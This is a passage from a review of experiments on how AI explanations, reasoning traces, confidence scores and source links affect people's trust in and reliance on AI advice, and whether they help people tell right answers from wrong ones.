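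The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then either a written explanation by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

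In another experiment with these puzzles, people who read Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. That was the lowest correction rate among the four groups with AI help, though the differences could be due to chance. A written argument may be harder to check against a pattern of shapes than against a paragraph.

### More reliance without better decisions

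Other experiments with language models found that explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, which had also worried researchers about older decision aids. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched people use ChatGPT to answer factual questions. One participant said that the more explanation it gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with a fictional model called Theta, whose answers came with or without supporting details. Palod and colleagues summarise the result: explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones.

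*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations raised average reliance on an AI's predictions without making people's decisions meaningfully more accurate. Because the AI was fairly accurate, this suggests that acceptance of wrong predictions rose more than acceptance of right ones, as may also have happened with the beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study. People who saw only the predictions showed some discernment, and more of them beat the AI's accuracy than in the group that read persuasive explanations. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation.

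In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. They were given the full text, passages retrieved by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. The explanations led to quick decisions but also to overreliance and lower accuracy, and long answers seemed to make this worse. These explanations replaced the evidence, whereas Palod and colleagues added reasoning to answers that people could not otherwise check.

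### Flawed reasoning and a confident tone

If people only glance at reasoning, mistakes in it should make little difference to them. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and the reasoning and verdict of OpenAI's GPT-4V on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers edited some of the reasoning so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. They also varied whether the verdict matched the label in an existing collection of moral scenarios.

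| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Trust when the verdict matched the label | Trust when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail, but the verdict mattered more. People trusted the AI more when it reached the expected verdict with the help of an invented detail (3.02) than when it reached the opposite verdict, which most of them presumably disagreed with, through reasoning with no planted flaw (1.97). On a moral question, people can compare the verdict with their own view, which they can't do with a hard physics problem.

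People who saw flawed reasoning and reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed the error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without a planted flaw. People who already distrusted the AI may have been quicker to report an error, so the difference doesn't prove that spotting one lowered trust. Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in reasoning by six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

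The wording of the reasoning also affected how often people reported an error. When it contained confident phrases such as "it is evident that", 40.5% of people reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the difference between them. The error-reporting percentages appear to include reasoning with no planted flaw, and some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues also had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether reasoning raises trust.

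### Longer and tidier reasoning

A reader might take length as a sign of care. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In the hiring experiment, however, participants agreed with the recommendation about as often after reading three paragraphs of reasoning (81.7%) as after reading one (81.3%). This surprised Chen and colleagues, because research on persuasion generally finds that fuller arguments persuade more. But Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely people thought an answer was to be right, while Chen and colleagues recorded a choice between hiring and not hiring, and someone can become surer of a decision without changing it.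 Chen and colleagues' participants had also formed a view of each candidate before reading any reasoning, and the extra paragraphs supported the same recommendation as the first.

The format of the reasoning can also mislead people. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, presented GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people in six formats and planted errors in some of it. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain series of steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong, and they reported high trust while being less willing to check.

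Visible reasoning can also change how people feel about a chatbot when their question has no correct answer. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot. Before each reply, it displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, thoughts that emphasised expertise, or no thoughts. Ratings of trust and empathy differed between the three versions. The paper describes the displayed thinking as a way for the chatbot to present itself, which is different from helping users check an answer.

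### Small samples and artificial error rates

The most favourable results for explanations come from experiments with 20 or 25 people in each group, while Chen and colleagues had about 250 per group. An effect as small as theirs would be undetectable in the smaller experiments. If the traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment had raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, the results would have looked much the same.

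Error rates in these experiments are also artificial. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, and Cohen and colleagues made 40% wrong. If people accepted answers at the rates Palod and colleagues report but the model were right 90% of the time, they would judge 59% of answers correctly with no explanation, 72% with a trace and 66% with arguments on both sides. The trace and the two-sided arguments did equally well in the experiment, but the trace would do better here because scepticism leads to more errors when most answers are right. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. In practice, people might also accept more answers once they learned that the model was usually right, and so catch fewer of its mistakes.

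GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to be the newest model whose reasoning people read in these experiments. Later models may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be harder for readers to spot.

Given these limits, the best-supported finding is that one-sided reasoning makes people agree with an AI slightly more often, even when they know the AI lacks something important. They probably also accept wrong advice more often, at least in some settings. It is unclear whether this increase is as large as the increase for right advice, and the answer may depend on whether people can check the reasoning against something they understand.

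A direct test would need far more data. If people accept about half of wrong answers to begin with, researchers would need roughly 1,570 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change. Palod and colleagues had about 100. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and each participant judges 40 answers, each group would need almost 400 people, and more after accounting for repeated judgements by the same person.

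## Why would seeing reasons raise trust without improving judgement?

People who see an AI's reasons often agree with it more without getting much better at noticing its mistakes. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, but no single one explains this. People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, find it too much work to check, or feel that they understand the system after reading it. They may also believe it because it is well written, approve of it because they already accept its conclusion, or assume a system is honest because it gives reasons. The effort of checking has been tested most directly as a mechanism. It explains why people miss mistakes, but not why an explanation would make them miss more.

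### A sign of competence

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that a message can persuade people by two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments, which requires ability and motivation. On the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments.

An AI's explanation could be such a cue. The user sees that the system has given a reason, assumes it knows what it is doing, and follows its advice without judging the reason. If so, an empty explanation should raise trust about as much as a real one, at least among people who aren't thinking hard. That happened with the nutrition app, but empty explanations did not significantly raise trust in the maths website.

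Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, measured the middle step, the judgement that a system is competent. They tested AI models on questions about pictures, choosing ones the models got right with a colour picture but wrong with a black-and-white copy. Participants always saw the pictures in colour and didn't know about the copies. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw explanations. When asked what season one picture showed, a model given the black-and-white copy answered "fall", explaining that "the trees are green and the grass is dry".

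When the system's answers were wrong, people rated it poorly, but less poorly if they also saw explanations. Its average rating for overall competence was about 1.7 on a five-point scale with answers alone and about 2.0 with explanations. Explanations also raised ratings of its ability to recognise colours from about 1.7 to 2.2, although it had seen no colours.

Sieker and colleagues call this an illusion of competence, which is accurate for colours. But ratings of shape recognition rose more, from about 2.2 to 2.8, and that may have been a correction, because the shapes were still visible after the colour was removed. People may also have responded to the content of the explanations. The models guessed colours from the context, so anyone who read that the trees were green had some evidence, though misleading, that the system could see green. Without a group that saw empty explanations, the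 experiment can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all.

Cues should matter most when people can't judge an answer for themselves. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, gave 162 people eight tasks that they couldn't judge for themselves, each with two possible labels. Participants chose a label, saw the label suggested by a system called SAL3, and could then change their choice. SAL3 chose its labels at random and was wrong half the time. People who also saw plausible explanations changed their answers to match SAL3's more often, felt more confident and reported more trust than people who saw only its labels.

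Spillner and colleagues found no such increase in switching with Eurovision songs, although their system was equally unreliable. They had half as many participants as Sadeghi and colleagues, and those participants may have known more about their task. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't include any tasks that were easy to judge, so they couldn't test whether difficulty explained the different results.

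### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice are often making a choice. They can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, solve the task alone, or check the AI's answer. They weigh the time and effort each option takes against the accuracy, money or satisfaction it brings, though not always consciously. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

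Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but a simple formula shows how it works. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *q* the chance of ending up with the right answer after checking, *r* the reward for a right answer and *c* the cost of the effort, in the same units as the reward. Checking is worthwhile if

(*q* − *p*) × *r* > *c*.

A good explanation lowers *c* or raises *q*. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation does neither, and people will accept as many wrong answers as before.

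Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50.

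The table shows how much each change reduced acceptance of wrong exits. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a larger figure means a larger reduction.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
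| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, in a later study | Hard | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

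On hard mazes, a highlighted path clearly helped people reject wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more work to follow, helped less. A larger bonus also reduced overreliance, as expected from the formula. If checking always led to the right answer, a participant who checked would earn an average of 0.2 cents more per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents more with the large one.

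In an exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes even more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong exit. In the last study, participants could receive 100 credits for working with only the AI's suggestion, or accept fewer credits to see an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

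It is less certain that explanations help more as tasks get harder. The study doesn't establish that explanations made no difference in easy mazes, because the interval for those mazes is wide enough to include the effect found in hard ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect of explanations depends on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, though they had expected it to.

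Mazes also suit the theory unusually well, because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right. A chart of an applicant's strengths doesn't prove that she should get the job. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that a maze can be hard to solve but easy to check, while a novice may find a chess move hard both to choose and to assess.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiment because the review task was too easy and the arguments about LSAT questions were too complicated. Both could be true, but unless researchers measure effort separately, they can blame almost any failure on a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard.

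A more basic problem is that the theory doesn't account for cases where explanations increase overreliance, as with the oddly designed apartment and the underrated job applicants. People can ignore an explanation, which leaves them with the same choice as people who saw only the advice. So if effort were all that mattered, explanations would reduce overreliance or leave it unchanged. In the apartment case, distraction may have caused the increase.

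### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work better than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations for four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

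One proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. Many AI explanations list such parts. A user who sees which features affected the output may feel that she understands the system, and so trust it more or stop looking for mistakes.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, examined whether explanations create this feeling and whether it lasts after people's understanding is tested. Participants imagined lending money through a website where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. They saw 16 loan requests in a table, with red shading for details that raised the predicted risk and blue for details that lowered it. Forty people took part on video calls with a researcher, and 107 alone online. They explored the table, wrote an account of how the AI worked, and tried to guess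 its predictions for new borrowers.

| When people rated their understanding (1 to 7) | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

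The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned only a little about the AI. Writing an account lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a researcher. That group spent about 11 minutes on the account, compared with seven for the online group. Most people working alone seem to have noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their results.

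But explanations can't have caused most of this overconfidence, because the online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any. The later rise to 4.75 may also have come partly from spending more time with the predictions, since no comparison group spent that time without explanations. The fall at the end could reflect disappointment as well as better self-knowledge. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they had answered five of the eight questions correctly, nearly twice the average score.

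*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives another reason to be wary of clarity. Participants had a good grasp of the content of the explanations they found easier to understand, but a poor grasp of the gaps in them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion could grow when people believe the source is an authority.

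The link between this feeling and trust is mostly an assumption. Chromik and colleagues did not measure trust or reliance. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that people with an illusion of understanding may rely on an AI too much or dismiss it without good reason, which would make their trust less accurate without necessarily raising it. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people feel they understood the algorithm better but did not raise their trust in it. Researchers could test the link by asking half the participants to write down how a system works before they take its advice. If an illusion of understanding causes overreliance, those participants should follow the system's wrong advice less often.

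### Fluent and confident wording

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who take personal problems to chatbots, links the illusion of understanding to the chatbot's style. A language model can turn a messy problem into an orderly story, with a chain of reasons and examples close to the user's life. According to the paper, a fluent and confident answer makes the matter feel settled, so people are less likely to check it elsewhere. The paper does not test this claim experimentally.

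Readers may believe a fluent explanation because it is easy to follow, and a confident one because the writer seems to know the answer. Either way, rewording an explanation without changing its content should change how often people accept the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Park and colleagues came closest to testing this, and their results suggest that a confident tone makes people report fewer errors without making them feel more trusting. Sieker and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations' fluency but did not vary it, so it remains unclear how much of the rise in perceived competence came from fluency. The effects of length have been inconsistent.

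### Agreeing with the conclusion

People may judge an AI's reasons by whether they already agree with its answer. Someone who thinks the answer is right has little motive to look for flaws in the argument, while someone who thinks it is wrong will look harder. If people do this, explanations should make them more confident when they and the AI make the same mistake, but shouldn't often persuade them to give up an answer they believed.

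Park and colleagues' results fit the first part, since people trusted flawed reasoning that reached the expected verdict more than sound reasoning that reached the opposite one. But the expected verdict was the label in a collection of moral scenarios, not each participant's own opinion. People may also have lowered their trust because they disliked the verdict, whatever they thought of the reasoning. A better test would record each person's view first, then show the same flaw in arguments for and against it.

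Prior agreement can't explain why people change their minds. In Sadeghi and colleagues' study, participants chose a label before they saw SAL3's, and those who saw explanations switched to its label more often. The hiring managers in Chen and colleagues' study also decided first, and seeing the AI's reasoning made them agree with it more often afterwards.

### Openness as honesty

Trust researchers often distinguish between believing someone is competent and believing they are honest and mean well. Giving reasons could affect only the second belief. A user may assume that a company with something to hide would not explain its system, and conclude that the company is honest. She would then rate the system's integrity more highly without thinking it more accurate or following more of its advice.

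Few of the experiments measured integrity separately. Ooge and colleagues did, and found no sign that empty explanations made the maths website seem more honest. Kizilcec's explanation of the grading method may have reassured disappointed learners by making the procedure seem fair, but his trust score combined fairness with accuracy and understanding, so it can't show which changed.

Explanations can also make a system seem less honest. Afroogh and colleagues describe research on chatbots that apologised for sexist behaviour. When an apology included an explanation, some participants thought the chatbot was making excuses and shifting blame to things like its training data.

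### Which experiments separate these ideas?

The maze studies offer the clearest test of whether people respond to a sign of competence or to the effort of checking. If any explanation made the AI seem competent, people who read written directions should have accepted more wrong exits than people who saw no explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between the two groups. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on hard mazes, which is difficult to explain if people respond only to the presence of reasons. But a long string of directions may not have looked much like a reason, and the researchers had designed the task to keep differences in trust from affecting the results.

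But with the nutrition app, more people said they trusted the algorithm when it gave empty explanations. Those explanations contained nothing to check, so easier checking can't explain the increase. This doesn't contradict the maze studies, which measured acceptance of wrong answers rather than reported trust.

In the job-applicant experiment, explanations kept people's ratings closer to the algorithm's wrong scores but did not noticeably change how competent or trustworthy people thought the algorithm was. This counts against several of the theories, because if explanations worked by making a system seem competent or honest, trust should have risen too. The explanations may instead have acted as an anchor, keeping people's attention on the algorithm's score so that their own estimates started from there. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention anchoring as one cause of overreliance that earlier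 researchers had proposed.

Researchers have directly varied how much effort checking takes and how confident the wording is. They have also measured how competent a system seems and how well people feel they understand it, but have mostly inferred that these judgements lead people to accept wrong advice. The roles of prior agreement and perceived honesty are even less certain. An experiment could compare the main ideas by giving people the same task with no explanation, an empty one, one that is hard to check and one that is easy to check. It would need separate ratings of the system's competence, its integrity and how well people felt they understood it, along with a record of how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

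### When following the advice is reasonable

Some of this reliance may be reasonable. If a user can't check an answer but knows that the system is right more often than she is, she will usually make fewer mistakes by following it, even though she will accept some wrong answers. When she can check, doing so may not be worth the effort. In the mazes with a one-cent bonus, someone who accepted every suggestion would still have been right about 80% of the time.

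Afroogh and colleagues defend a version of this view. They compare AI to acetaminophen, a painkiller that people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Patients rely on it because clinical trials have tested it. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify AI systems similarly, so that users don't need to understand them.

This argument can justify relying heavily on a system, but it doesn't by itself justify relying on it more because it gives an explanation. If a user knows that a system is right 80% of the time, and every answer comes with an equally convincing explanation, she can't use the explanations to tell which answers are right. She should rely on the system as much as she would without the explanations.

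Explanations do justify more reliance if right answers tend to come with better ones. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and its explanation makes sense for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a sensible explanation, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.83.

After an explanation that makes no sense, the chance that the system is right falls to 50%. A reasonable user would therefore trust the system only slightly more after a good explanation, but much less after a bad one. The people who read DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces seem to have reacted too strongly to the ones they found helpful.

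The defence also depends on users knowing how reliable the system is. Sadeghi and colleagues' participants did not know that SAL3 was guessing, and the tasks gave them little chance to find out. They might reasonably have assumed that a system that could give reasons did better than chance, but the developers would have known that it did not. Even an accurate overall record can mislead people about particular cases. A clinician who had seen only the normal predictions of one of Jabbour and colleagues' biased models would have had good reason to follow its biased predictions too.

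## Which forms of transparency help people to tell right answers from wrong ones?

Transparency can help people tell right answers from wrong ones when it gives them something they can check that differs between the two. Links to sources helped people do this in one large experiment. Accurate confidence scores helped people decide when to follow a system but did not make their decisions more accurate. Warning people that a system was overconfident mostly made them more sceptical of all its advice.

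### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Explanations help people make decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, as Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). The highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes let people do this, because tracing a path is much easier than finding one.

Many mathematical problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. Finding such a colouring for a large network can take an impractically long time, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, a reader can follow a proof that she could never have found herself.

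An AI whose answers are this easy to check can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. If both people can always tell whether the AI is right, and use their own answer when it is wrong, Avery scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Both have perfect discernment, but Blake still makes far more mistakes.

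Many checks can confirm an answer but can't refute it. If the AI's route runs through a wall, there may still be another way out. A slight change to the question can also make checking harder. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do better if they saw the shortest route to each exit. Even then, people would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

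The same kind of explanation can make one answer easy to check and be useless for checking another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader only has to read that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reviewer may still end by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read the rest of the review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

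On this view, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful. If the AI found the maze's exit some other way and drew the route afterwards, the route is just as easy to check. A list of all the numbers in a large statistical model is faithful, but few people could use it to check an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be more useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or predicting how it will handle new cases.

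The user must also know enough to recognise a right answer. Psychologists had earlier found, similarly, that a group member who has solved a maths puzzle can usually persuade the others if they understand the rules, but that nobody can demonstrate the right answer to a question of taste.

### How well does the evidence fit?

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people had an AI's advice and explanations. They judged that the explanations let people verify the advice in only five, including the mazes and several kinds of question answering. In all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either people or the AI alone.

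The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, after the results had been published. One of their judgements looks doubtful. They classed arguments about law-school admission questions as impossible to verify, yet in Cohen and colleagues' later experiment, people who read such arguments by ChatGPT-5 were clearly more accurate than the AI alone. Fok and Weld allow for cases like this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, but that makes the theory harder to refute. A fairer test would measure how quickly and accurately people can check each kind of explanation, then use this to predict which kinds will help.

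Expecting a person working with an AI to do better than either would alone is also a demanding standard. An explanation could help people tell right answers from wrong ones without meeting that standard, especially if the AI is much more accurate than they are.

For some tasks, no explanation could meet the standard, because the outcome isn't settled yet. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend can check that an AI has the defendant's correct age and criminal record, but not that its prediction will come true. Many of the tasks on the list are predictions like this.

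### Confidence scores

An accurate confidence score separates answers that are probably right from those that are little better than guesses, although it doesn't let anyone verify an answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether Americans in a 1994 census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as occupation and marital status, and made their own prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half of them also read how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

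Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence score used its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, participants used the prediction much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to use it less when its confidence was below 60%. This held even for participants who couldn't see the AI's prediction before handing a case over to it.

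However, their final predictions were no more accurate. Participants alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI about 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. In a yes-or-no task, an adviser who is more accurate than you on some group of cases must be right in more than half of your disagreements about them. So even when the AI's confidence was low, participants who disagreed with it would have done better on average by switching to its answer. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and people rarely disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high.

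The scores therefore led participants to rely on the AI at more suitable moments, which would have helped if they had known things the AI didn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give them this advantage by hiding marital status from the AI in half the conditions, but the AI was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84%), so the extra information helped participants little. The scores also increased reliance on the AI overall, rather than simply making people sceptical.

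Nine more people saw a chart of how each fact had counted for or against a prediction of high income. When the AI's confidence was low, the bars should have roughly balanced, which an attentive user might have taken as a warning. But these people followed the AI about equally often at all levels of confidence, as did those who saw neither a chart nor a score. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result fits the idea that a confidence score is easier to use than a chart from which users have to work out the AI's confidence themselves.

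### Confidence scores that are wrong

People can use a confidence score well only if it is accurate, and they may not notice when it isn't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

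Only 26% of people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was too low. The three groups reported nearly the same level of trust but behaved differently. The rate of misuse, Li and colleagues' term for following wrong advice, was 28% with accurate scores and 41% with the overconfident AI. The rate of disuse, or rejecting right advice, was 73% with accurate scores and 83% with the underconfident AI.

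Those rates can't be the shares of wrong and right advice that people accepted, because a group that accepted 28% of wrong advice and 27% of right advice could not have adopted 57% of all advice, as the group with accurate scores did. The direction of the changes is still informative, but subtracting one rate from the other doesn't measure how well people told right advice from wrong. How much people improved on their first answers is a safer guide.

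In a second experiment, another 126 people got help judging the scores. Before ten practice photographs, they read whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate about itself. They also learned the right answer after each photograph, and how accurate they and the AI had been overall. They then judged 30 more photographs without this feedback, as people in the first experiment had done.

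| AI's average stated confidence | Noticed the error, no help | Noticed the error, with help | Accuracy gained from advice, no help | Accuracy gained from advice, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The help made most people aware that the scores were wrong, but it barely improved their decisions. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41 to 32% while disuse rose from 73 to 80%, so people rejected more of the good advice as well as more of the bad. They also reported trusting the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. They would have done better to subtract about ten points from each score and keep using the scores. Instead, they seem to have concluded that an AI with inaccurate scores would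 also be wrong about photographs.

When the scores were accurate, the same help didn't make people more sceptical, which suggests that the scepticism came from learning that the scores were inaccurate rather than from paying attention to calibration. The comparison between experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within each one, because Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the experiments.

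### Links to sources

A source can show that a particular answer is wrong, which a confidence score can't do. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and her colleagues tested this with 308 people and a fictional model called Theta. Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

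The first two columns below show how often people's final answer matched Theta's. Discernment and overall accuracy can be calculated from those figures because right and wrong answers were equally common.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
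| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more sceptical of everything.

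Kim and colleagues found that explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 5, but the difference between these effects was not significant. When people already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 7 points and with wrong ones by about 9, which undid much of the sources' help in avoiding mistakes. People may feel less need to open a source when they already have an explanation to read.

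Participants clicked on at least one link in only 28% of the tasks with sources alone, and in 22 to 25% of those that also had an explanation. If the links had influenced only the people who opened them, agreement with wrong answers would have had to fall by about 36 points among those people to produce the average drop of 10 points. The links may even have made many of those who didn't click trust Theta more. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

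With links alone, people also spent about half a minute longer on Theta's wrong answers (1.39 minutes against 0.89) and 11 seconds longer on its right ones. They may have used the extra time on wrong answers to resolve conflicts between Theta and its sources, since 45 people described siding with the sources when the two disagreed. But when Theta was wrong, sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, which were usually wrong too.

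Kim and colleagues found that all of these links were real, relevant and generally accurate, even when Theta's answer was false. But they cite other research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources didn't support. A link to a page that repeats the mistake wouldn't help the reader catch it, and a link that nobody opens can make the answer look more transparent without helping anyone check it.

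### Contradictions and warnings

Contradictions in Theta's explanations sometimes revealed that its answers were wrong. One explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but it also gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is a share of about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions like this than when there was no explanation.

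In this experiment, a contradiction in an explanation always meant that the answer was wrong. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained one, so a user who relied on contradictions alone would accept the other nine wrong answers. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and those three questions may have been easier to judge for other reasons. The explanations were also under 180 words long, so a reader could compare the two numbers without searching for them.

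A system could also tell people that an answer is poorly supported. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested this with answers that a language model had written from retrieved documents. People compared a good answer with a weaker one, which either covered only one side of the topic or came from the model's memory instead of documents. They said which they trusted more, then judged the pair again with explanations added. The good answer came with supporting passages or a note that it covered the topic broadly. The weaker one came with a warning, for example that it had "no traceable origin".

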